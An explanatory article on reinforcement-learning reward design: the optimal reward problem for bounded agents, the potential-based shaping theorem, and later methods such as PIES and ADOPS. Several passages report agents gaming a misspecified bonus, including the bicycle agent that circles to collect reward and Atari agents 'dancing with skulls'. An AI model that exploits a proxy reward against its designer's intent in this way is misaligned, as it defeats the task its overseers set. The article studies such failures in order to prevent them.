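# Whether an altered internal reward can outperform the task reward for a bounded agent

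## Two jobs of a reward: judging the agent and guiding it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent's designer writes the rule that produces it. Usually the designer uses the same rule to train the agent and to judge how well it does. Since around 2009, some researchers have questioned this practice. They argue that an agent with too little experience, computing time, memory or knowledge of its surroundings can score higher on the designer's task if it pursues a different reward, even one that would make a perfect agent do worse.

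### How an agent learns and plans

At each step, the agent's environment is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state, often with some randomness. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

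What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of its future rewards. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew the true Q-values would only have to pick the action with the largest one.

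Q-learning is a standard way to estimate them from experience. The agent starts with a table of guesses, often all zero. Each time action a takes it from state s to state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R(s′) is the reward on arrival, the maximum is over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.1 and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a long corridor. The first arrival raises the estimate for the last step to 0.1. The next pass raises the estimate for the step before that to about 0.01. The correction moves back one step per pass, so the reward takes many passes to affect the first move. Until then the agent depends on luck, and most Q-learning agents take a random action some fraction of the time to keep exploring.

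An agent can also plan. For this it needs a model, an estimate P(s′ | s, a) of where each action leads, which it can build by counting what happened before. It then looks n steps ahead:

Qₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

The sum runs over the possible next states, and n is the planning depth. Setting Q₀ to zero means the agent ignores rewards beyond n steps. Planning deeper takes much more computation. With four actions to choose from, there are more than a million possible ten-step sequences.

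### The chess designer

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, illustrates the two jobs with a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. The obvious reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss. This reward is exactly right for judging the program but poor for guiding it. A planner that looks a few moves ahead will find neither a win nor a loss from most positions, so it will rate all its moves alike. A learner gets only one informative reward per game. The designer might therefore add a reward for capturing the opponent's queen, which happens sooner and more often, even though the designer does not value the capture for its own sake.

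The danger is that the program may capture queens and still lose the game. This is why the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, advises that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Few people follow this advice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule for one of the book's agents, whose reward includes a bonus for exploration.

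The task reward is the one the designer uses to judge the agent. The internal reward is the one the agent learns from or plans with, and it may or may not be the same as the task reward. This distinction is older than the work on reward design. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function that scores an agent as external to the agent and part of the designer's problem; the agent may carry a copy of it but need not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly separates a designer who has preferences from an agent that learns from the signal the designer supplies.

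The objective that guides an agent already differs from the one used to judge it more often than designers acknowledge. Sorg notes that Q-learning agents commonly maximise a discounted sum of rewards, while their designers score them on the undiscounted sum.

Another, better-known reason the two rewards may differ is that designers cannot write down what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies the case where the agent optimises a proxy because the true preferences are too complex to specify. Sorg sets this difficulty aside. His designer knows the task reward exactly and has to decide whether to give it to the agent.

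### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues first posed the problem in 2009 for animals, with evolution in the designer's place. In Sorg's version for artificial agents it reads

R⋆ = argmax over R in ℛ of E[U₀(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩]

G is the agent, with everything about it fixed except its internal reward R. M is the environment. Running G(R) in M produces a history h, the full sequence of observations and actions. Because both agent and environment may involve chance, h is a random draw. The task return U₀(h) is the sum of the rewards that the task reward R₀ assigns along that history, added up in the way the designer cares about. E takes the average over histories. ℛ is the set of internal rewards the designer is willing to consider, and R⋆ is the member with the highest average task return.

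The internal reward R appears only inside G(R), so it affects the score only through the behaviour it produces. R⋆ therefore depends on both the agent and the environment, and a different learning rate or planning depth may require a different reward. Booth and colleagues accordingly define a reward as optimal for a "learning context" (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) or for a distribution of such contexts.

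Let J(R) be the expected task return when the agent pursues R, and let R⋆ be a reward in ℛ that maximizes J. If ℛ includes the task reward R₀, then J(R⋆) ≥ J(R₀), because R⋆ does at least as well as every reward in ℛ. This inequality requires no assumptions about the agent or the environment.

For the same reason, the inequality guarantees almost nothing. If an agent ignores its reward and acts at random, every R gives the same J, so the inequality holds but the gain is zero. The inequality also doesn't account for the work of finding R⋆. In Sorg's first experiment, the internal reward consisted of just three numbers, but the grid he searched contains about 59,000 combinations, and he had to score each one by running the agent repeatedly. An agent that starts with the winning reward therefore benefits from a great deal of experience that the agent with the task reward never had, and comparing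 their learning curves does not show this. Real searches also estimate J from a limited number of runs, so the apparent winner may actually be worse than R₀.

### Four agents and their order

A more informative claim has to describe the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, call an agent bounded if it has finitely many internal states, a rule that updates the state after each observation, and a policy that picks actions from the state alone. Any program on a real computer fits this definition, since it cannot store histories of arbitrary length. But finite memory does not hurt performance if the environment is small enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead compares a bounded agent with the optimal one, using a limit on how much more often the bounded agent fails and the goal depth up to which that limit holds. The relevant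 sense for reward design is closer to the second. A limitation counts if it reduces the task reward the agent gets in the environment at hand.

Sorg's framework represents an agent's limits as limits on the designer's choices. Let θ stand for everything about the agent except its reward, such as its architecture, learning rate and planning depth. The designer of a bounded agent can choose θ only from a limited set Θ. The unbounded set contains every possible mapping from histories to actions, however much computation it would take. Pairing each set with each of the two kinds of reward gives four classes of agent, and the best agent in each class is the one that does best by the task reward.

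| | Best affordable agent (θ in Θ) | Best agent without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the task reward | A | B |
| Pursues the best reward in ℛ | C | D |

If ℛ contains the task reward, moving right or down in the table enlarges the set over which the designer optimises. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D.

B and D are equal. Some mapping from histories to actions earns the highest expected task return possible in M. The unbounded set contains that mapping, so B attains the maximum. D is also a mapping from histories to actions, whatever its internal reward, so it cannot exceed B. An unbounded agent therefore gains nothing from a change of reward, and the full order is A ≤ C ≤ B = D. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured this point about unbounded agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and under the thesis's definitions it follows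 from the short argument above.

"Unbounded" is a demanding standard here. When the designer does not know which of several environments the agent will face, Sorg treats them as a single environment that starts by selecting one at random. The best mapping is then a learner that explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, and computing such a learner is usually infeasible. So an ordinary Q-learning agent that runs out of time before it has learned the task counts as bounded, even on a fast machine.

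Whether there is a gap between A and C remains open. The central claim of the thesis is that the inequality is strict for many environments and many sets Θ, meaning that the best feasible agent with a chosen reward earns more than the best feasible agent with the task reward. This is not obvious because, as Sorg concedes, an agent that is bad at maximising one return will generally be bad at maximising others too. The hope is that the agent's failures are uneven, and that some other reward encourages behaviour that this agent can manage and that also serves the task. A further claim is that the kind of limit on the agent indicates the kind of reward that will help.

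The look-ahead formula shows that an altered reward can help only at intermediate planning depths, so the gain does not keep growing as the limit becomes more severe. At depth zero every action has value zero under any reward, so the agent acts at random and no reward can help it. With enough depth the task reward already yields optimal behaviour. Sorg and colleagues found the gain at intermediate depths when they varied the depth in a small foraging world.

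The claim also assumes that the designer is choosing from a limited family of agents, those that learn or plan to maximise whatever reward they receive. Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal agent as the best program that a given machine can run. In their example, a chess program on a personal computer that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time, so the bounded-optimal program is the one that scores best with the clock running. If Θ contains every program the machine can run, it already includes every agent with an altered reward. The designer could have picked any of those agents directly, so A equals C. An altered reward can therefore help only when Θ is narrower. Sorg states this restriction explicitly. It is reasonable because nobody knows how to search the space of all programs, but it means that the internal reward is a convenient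 way to shape behaviour and does not overcome the machine's limits.

### Better than what?

Experiments on altered rewards measure them against three different rivals, and a win over one need not carry over to the others.

An altered reward is usually tested by comparing the agent that uses it with the same agent using the task reward. If the altered reward clearly does better, that may be reason enough for an engineer to adopt it, but the result doesn't explain why it worked. The altered reward may have the same optimal policies as the task reward and only be easier to learn from, in which case the agent has the same goal as before and better guidance toward it.

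To show that a different goal helps, an altered reward has to outperform the best potential-based reward. Potential-based shaping assigns a number to each state and adds the discounted change in that number to the task reward, which provably preserves the optimal policies. If the number is zero everywhere, the result is the task reward itself, so the best reward of this form never does worse than the task reward and may do much better. Sorg maintains that for some agents and environments, an altered reward outperforms even the best potential-based reward.

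The remaining alternative to an internal reward is to keep the task reward and improve the agent. The 2010 paper distinguishes the settings a designer happens to favour from the best settings the designer's resources allow, which makes six classes of agent where the thesis has four. Its ordering of these classes leaves open whether an agent with the favoured settings and the best internal reward does better than one with the best settings and the task reward. Sorg and colleagues call the search for the best settings intractable and keep the settings fixed in their experiments while they vary the reward. The thesis defends this by treating the fixed setting as a set Θ with a single member. This is logically sound but narrows the claim, because a designer with spare computing time could keep the task reward and tune the exploration rate or plan more deeply instead. In some cases in the foraging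 world, a good internal reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. Whether searching for such a reward takes less computation than planning more deeply depends on how long the agent will run, since the search is done once and deeper planning adds computation at every step.

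## Proofs about reward changes that keep the optimal policies

The theory of reward shaping began with an experiment in which an added reward taught an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely balance almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they added a reward for driving towards it, with no matching penalty for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that followed, quotes their report that the agent instead learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

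A small example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Put the goal three steps away on a straight track, make it worth 1, and end the ride there. Let the discount be 0.99, and pay a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the goal. Riding straight to the goal earns

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 1.1 ≈ 1.28

Stepping forward and back for ever earns the bonus on every other step:

0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + 0.99⁴ × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

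By the task reward alone, the straight ride earns 0.98 and the loop earns nothing.

More training does not fix this. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They rewarded the agent for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 100 episodes, each a fresh attempt from the start, the agent got worse at reaching the goal because it learned to follow the loops.

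### The theorem and why it holds

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is potential-based shaping. With Φ(s) for the potential of state s, the bonus for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer adds F to the task reward R. By the theorem, for any Φ, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R.

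The proof takes one sum. Suppose an agent follows any policy at all and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. With bounded potentials and a discount below 1, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, write out in full. The shaping rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did along the way. For every policy π,

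Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q here assumes that the agent follows π after its first action, and Q′ is the same quantity with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

Because the identity holds for every policy, shaping preserves the order of any two policies as well as the optimum. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best under the shaped reward is also 0.05 below the best under the task reward.

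On the bicycle track, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one step towards the goal, 0.2 after two, and 0 at the goal itself, for a reason explained below. The first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Stepping back earns −0.1, which discounts to −0.099, so the loop earns 0 in total. The straight ride earns 0.98, as it did without shaping. If the designer drops the factor γ from the formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the first lap earns 0.001, and riding in circles for ever is worth about 0.05.

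The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful than others. Klassen describes the best case, where Φ(s) equals the optimal value of s. The optimal value under the shaped reward is then zero in every state. The best action gives a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action gives less, so the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. A designer who needs to train an agent won't know the optimal values but can estimate them.

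Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1. Since an attempted move made roughly 0.8 steps of progress, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, to represent a designer who gets the scale wrong. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. Shaping sped up learning in both versions, even with the rougher estimates.

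### What other bonuses risk

The theorem's converse is that adding any bonus F that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some task. To sketch the proof, suppose every episode ends in a state s₀ that gives no further reward. If F differs between two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state, the task reward can be higher for the action with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonuses. Adding F then makes the other action the better choice.

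Otherwise F depends only on the two states. Define a potential Φ(s) = −F(s, s₀), with Φ(s₀) = 0. Since F is not potential-based, F(s₁, s₂) differs from γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) for some pair of states s₁ and s₂. Build an environment in which the agent in s₁ can go to s₀ directly or through s₂. The bonus for the direct route is −Φ(s₁), and the bonus for the detour is F(s₁, s₂) − γΦ(s₂). These bonuses differ by some amount Δ. Let the task reward favour the route with the smaller bonus by half of Δ. An agent that also receives F will then take the wrong route.

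The environment in this argument is chosen to suit the bonus. In the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues therefore claim only that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process that describes the task).

A designer who knows the environment can often use a bonus that the theorem does not cover. If the bonus on the bicycle track is reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, the straight ride earns 1.01 and the loop 0.50, so riding straight is the best policy, as it is under the task reward. But if the goal were worth 0.4 instead of 1, the straight ride would earn only 0.42, and the loop would again be better. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Adding the task reward to itself doubles every return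 and changes no optimal policy, yet in any non-trivial environment the added reward is not a difference of potentials.

The converse therefore counts against using an arbitrary bonus without looking at the environment, but not against a reward that a designer has tested in that environment, as the optimal reward problem requires.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what potential-based shaping does inside a learner. Take two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate α and the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and starts from some table of guesses Q. The other receives only the task reward, but its table Q̃ starts higher by Φ(s) in every entry for state s. When the shaped agent takes action a in s, earns task reward r and arrives in s′, it corrects its entry by α times

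r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the Q-value of its own state turns this into

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + γ max Q̃(s′, a′) − Q̃(s, a)

which is exactly the correction the unshaped agent makes. Both tables change by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them stays at Φ(s).

The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing the Q-values within a state will act the same way with either table. This covers the greedy rule, which takes the action with the largest Q-value; the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for a fixed share of random actions; and the softmax rule, which turns differences between Q-values into probabilities. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to Sarsa and similar methods. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action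 the agent actually takes next.

For these learners, potential-based shaping gives the agent better first guesses without changing its goal. In the long corridor of the earlier Q-learning example, a good potential would immediately supply estimates for the first steps. Wiewiora concluded that when states are few enough to list, the designer should write the potential into the initial table instead. With continuous states there is no table to fill in, so shaping may still be easier.

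The equivalence also means that a bad potential harms learning as much as bad initial Q-values do. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which the agent must find a goal. If the initial Q-values are below their optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time. Two potentials with the same guarantee about optimal policies can therefore differ this much in sample complexity.

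### When the episode ends

The cancellation in the proof relies on the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinking to zero. If the episode stops after T steps, that term remains and depends on where the agent ended up. Suppose a ditch one step from the start of the bicycle track ends the ride and gives no reward. A potential of 2 on the ditch would add 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 to a ride that goes straight into it, about twice the discounted reward for reaching the goal.

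Behboudian and colleagues give the usual repair, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this has to include the last state of any episode that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, which is common and easy to overlook. Without discounting, the proof needs a further condition. In Klassen's version, the agent must be certain to reach a final state under every policy, and that state must also have a potential of zero.

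When the potential is zero at the end, the agent loses on its last step whatever potential it has built up. On the bicycle track, the step into the goal carries a shaping reward of −0.2. Müller and Kudenko derive from this that if the agent's value estimates all start at zero, the potential next to the goal must stay below the goal's reward. Otherwise, the step into the goal will at first look worse than the others.

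### Potentials that change or depend on the action

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change while the agent learns. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the form as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The sum still cancels because the number the agent receives on arriving in a state is the number it pays on leaving. If a program recalculates the potential between arrival and departure, the two no longer match. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence with initial values does not survive this extension, since no single starting table reproduces a potential that keeps moving.

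A potential can also depend on the action. Wiewiora, with Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, proposed

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

in 2003, so that a designer could recommend particular actions as well as particular states. The shaping rewards now total −Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions open to the agent in the same state. The action with the largest shaped Q-value may therefore be the wrong one. To recover the optimal policy of the task, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares.

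### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People who know a task often have advice that does not translate directly into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in two states, and so assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it there, the difference in potential is zero (ignoring the discount), so the agent gets no extra reward.

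Their solution lets the expert write any bonus she likes, R†(s, a), and has the agent learn a matching potential as it goes. The agent keeps an additional table Φ(s, a), which it updates as if it were estimating returns from the negated bonus, −R†. Once the estimates settle, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging this equation makes the average shaping reward γ E[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) equal to R†(s, a), the bonus the expert asked for. To keep the guarantee, Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the total shift in the Q-values equals the initial potential Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at zero, there is no shift, and the agent can act greedily as usual.

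In the experiments on the 20 × 20 grid, the agent that received the converted advice learned much faster than the agent without advice, while the agent that received the raw bonus drifted into loops. The converted advice also outperformed the alternatives on the cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The raw bonus did less harm there because the aim is to keep the episode going, which a loop does.

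The two promises are in tension. A shaping reward that equals the expert's bonus on average leaves the agent, on average, with the task reward plus that bonus, the reward that made the other agent ride in loops. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. At time t the Q-values are off by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), and the initial potential gives the right offset only for the first state and action. Starting the table at zero does not keep the later potentials at zero, so the guarantee fails.

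The original experiments hid the problem because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice on a grid of four squares, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the advice gave 1 for each move away from it. The agent with the converted advice never settled on the shortest route. Raising the initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% made no difference. When they corrected the method by adding the current potential back before each choice, the agent found the shortest route despite the harmful advice.

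But the corrected method no longer benefited from good advice. With an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than one with no adviser. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice pushes the potential down over time. The value the agent adds back is then lower than the values used in its earlier shaping rewards, and the difference counts against the actions the adviser recommended.

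### Fading the advice out

The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose leaves the reward alone. In policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only. It learns the advice table Φ separately, again from the negated bonus, and uses it only when it chooses an action, by taking the one with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, advice doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the usual proof that an ordinary learner converges to the optimal policy applies.

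PIES found the shortest route on the four-square grid under bad advice. With good advice, it beat the unadvised learner slightly on that grid and more clearly on the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole. The comparison slightly favors PIES because Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice, with 5 episodes of fading for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess, and could prolong the harm from bad advice by fading it too slowly or waste good advice by fading it too quickly.

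### Equally safe potentials, unequal learning

Even a potential equal to the optimal values can fail to help if it does not suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential on a 25 × 25 grid, where the best action in each state earned a shaped reward of zero and every other action earned less. Agents whose Q-values all started at zero found the route quickly, but those whose Q-values all started at 1 or at −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

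This happens because of how the first update works. If every Q-value starts at the same number q, the first visit to an action raises its estimate when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q and lowers it when the reward is below that. When q is too high, the estimate falls for every action, including the best one, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. When q is too low, the estimate for a poor action that the agent happens to try first rises above those of the untried actions, so the agent keeps repeating it.

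Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by shifting the potential of all non-terminal states by a constant:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b / (1 − γ)

This shift adds b to the shaped reward of every step that doesn't end the episode. If r is the usual task reward per step, choosing b = (1 − γ)q − r cancels the effects of q and r. The shifted potential ranks the non-terminal states as before and has the same guarantee.

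They tested the shift with Q-learning on a grid, using a discount of 0.95 and initial values of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the route within 250,000 steps when b matched the formula, but not with any other value they tried. With a reward of −1 per step and the matching shift, some runs converged quickly and others never did. For initial values of zero, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers all non-terminal potentials by 20. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so the agent gains 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it is cut off after 250 steps. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

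The pattern held for a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. On cart-pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, the agent learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, and had almost no success with shifts above zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and learned the best policies with 1, the value the formula gives.

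No shift removes every wrong signal. Müller and Kudenko show that, where potentials are positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward if δ is smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With a discount of 0.99 and a potential of 10, the agent is penalized for any gain below about 0.1. Their experiments use potentials that grow exponentially, which makes such errors rarer. These details determined whether an agent with a fixed budget of steps learned the task at all, although every version had the same optimal policies.

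### Correcting a bonus action by action

All the potential-based methods above preserve the optimum by making the total shaping reward independent of the agent's choices, once the agent has added back any potential that depends on the action. Forbes and colleagues observe that this condition is stricter than necessary. The bonus may favour some actions over others, as long as it doesn't make a suboptimal action as good as an optimal one or favour one optimal action over another.

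Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) starts with any bonus and changes it in only two cases. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse than the agent's current policy by the task reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good by the task reward, but the bonus makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

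The proof needs accurate value estimates and assumes that training never settles on an unstable policy. Forbes and colleagues call a policy unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that the corrected reward favours over any mixture of the two. They consider the assumption reasonable for any competent learner in the limit, but it is less secure for a neural network with imperfect estimates and a fixed amount of training.

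They tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent that explores at random almost never scores. The bonus was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. RND can change the optimal policy, and earlier researchers had seen agents in this game seek out danger to earn the bonus, a behavior they called "dancing with skulls".

The older ways of making such a bonus safe did badly. One of them takes back the whole bonus on the last step of the episode, which makes the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. To cancel earlier bonuses, the final penalty has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step. With episodes of up to 4,500 steps and a discount of 0.99, the penalty reached around 10¹⁹, and the agent learned to stand still. A version that took each bonus back one step later avoided this growth but still scored significantly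 below plain RND.

Forbes and colleagues also tried PIES, with the bonus fading to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance dropped sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. They attribute the good start partly to the size of the bonus, since an agent given half the usual RND bonus also learned faster. The later drop is consistent with the agent still needing the bonus when it ran out. PIES guarantees that such an agent will eventually become optimal, but only if training continues long enough after the bonus reaches zero.

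The best results came from ADOPES, a variant that applies no correction at first and phases it in during training. The agent explores with the raw bonus early on and receives the corrected bonus later, when its value estimates are better. ADOPES ended above plain RND with a p-value of 0.038, over 20 runs of each. This is weak evidence, because the p-value is one of eight in the comparison and would not pass the usual correction for multiple tests, and because the experiment covers a single game. The advantage over PIES is much clearer, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions of ADOPS.

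### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares policies and does not bound how long an agent takes to find a good one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that a terrible potential does limited damage, because the optimal policy stays the same and the agent only learns more slowly. This reasoning applies to an agent that eventually learns the optimal policy. If the potential on the bicycle track is reversed, so that it falls by 0.1 with each step towards the goal, an agent that looks one step ahead will ride away from the goal, although the optimal policies have not changed.

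The guarantee also becomes harder to apply when the shaping changes during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of methods that adjust the reward as the agent learns, including some that use language models. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of these adjustments relates to the learner's stability.

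Conversely, a reward without the guarantee can help a limited agent. The original bonus of 0.1 for each step forward makes the loop worth 5.03 to an agent with unlimited foresight. An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead gets no guidance from the task reward at the start of the track, because the goal is three steps away. With the bonus, it rides straight to the goal.

The bonus guides agents with less foresight to the goal, but an agent that looks three steps ahead never reaches it. One step from the goal, it can finish now for a reward of 1.1, or step back, step forward and then finish for about 1.18. It steps back, and it makes the same choice every time it returns.

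However, a potential that rises by 0.1 with each step towards the goal also gets the short-sighted agents there, and it does not trap the agent that looks further ahead. On this track, a designer therefore gains nothing by using the flawed bonus and giving up the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

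## Proofs about limited experience

A slot machine with two arms can show how an altered reward helps a learner with little experience. Arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B always pays 1, but the learner doesn't know this and has only ten pulls. It estimates each arm's value as the average of what that arm has paid so far, or 0 if the arm hasn't been pulled. It always pulls the arm with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random.

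If the first pull happens to be B, the learner stays with B and earns 10. If it is A, the estimates are 0.5 and 0, so the learner stays with A and earns 5. On average it earns 7.5.

Now let the learner value each pull at the estimated payoff plus a bonus of 1.2/(n + 1), where n counts its earlier pulls of that arm. If it starts with A, it next values A at 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the untried B at 1.2, so it switches to B and stays there. If it starts with B, it stays until the bonus for B falls to about 0.2, tries A once on the sixth or seventh pull, and goes back to B. It earns 9.5 in both cases.

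A learner that already knows both payoffs earns 10 without the bonus. With the bonus, it tries A on the second pull, because 0.5 + 1.2 is more than 1 + 0.6, and earns only 9.5. The same bonus adds 2 to the earnings of the learner that doesn't know the payoffs.

The ignorant learner could have earned its 9.5 without a novelty bonus. If each pull counts as an episode, a potential of 1.2 subtracts 1.2 from both payoffs, which has the same effect as starting both estimates at 1.2. The learner again tries each arm once. This works because the payoffs are fixed. When they are random, one unlucky pull can make such a learner abandon the better arm permanently, so it needs an incentive to try that arm again.

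### How fast a bonus can fade

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, supplies that reason. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner pulls the arm with the largest

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n the number of pulls of that arm. The average of n random payoffs typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus of this size nearly always covers the error. While it does, the better arm's score is at least its true mean, and a worse arm's score is at most its own mean plus twice the bonus. The learner therefore pulls an arm that is worse by Δ only while twice the bonus is at least Δ, which gives

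n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ²

An arm that is worse than the best by 0.5 gets at most about 220 of the first thousand pulls and 440 of the first million, plus a few for the rare occasions when an average strays too far from its true value. This bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall against a learner that pulled the best arm every time. The learner computes only one sum for each arm.

With many states, the learner also has to plan a route to the actions it has rarely tried. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) describes the usual guarantee for this setting, known as PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is within ε of the optimal one on all but a limited number of steps. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of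 states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. The bad steps can come at any time, so a learner may do well for a long time and then go wrong again.

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, meets this standard with a crude rule. The learner assumes an action has a very high value in a state until it has tried the action there a fixed number of times. After that, it relies on the frequencies it has observed. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a replacement called V-MAX, say that R-max performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

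Model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus (MBIE-EB) reduces its optimism gradually. The learner plans in a model built from observed frequencies and adds β/√n to the reward of each action, where n is now the number of times it has taken that action in that state. Strehl and Littman (2008) analyzed the method theoretically in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, and it is also PAC-MDP.

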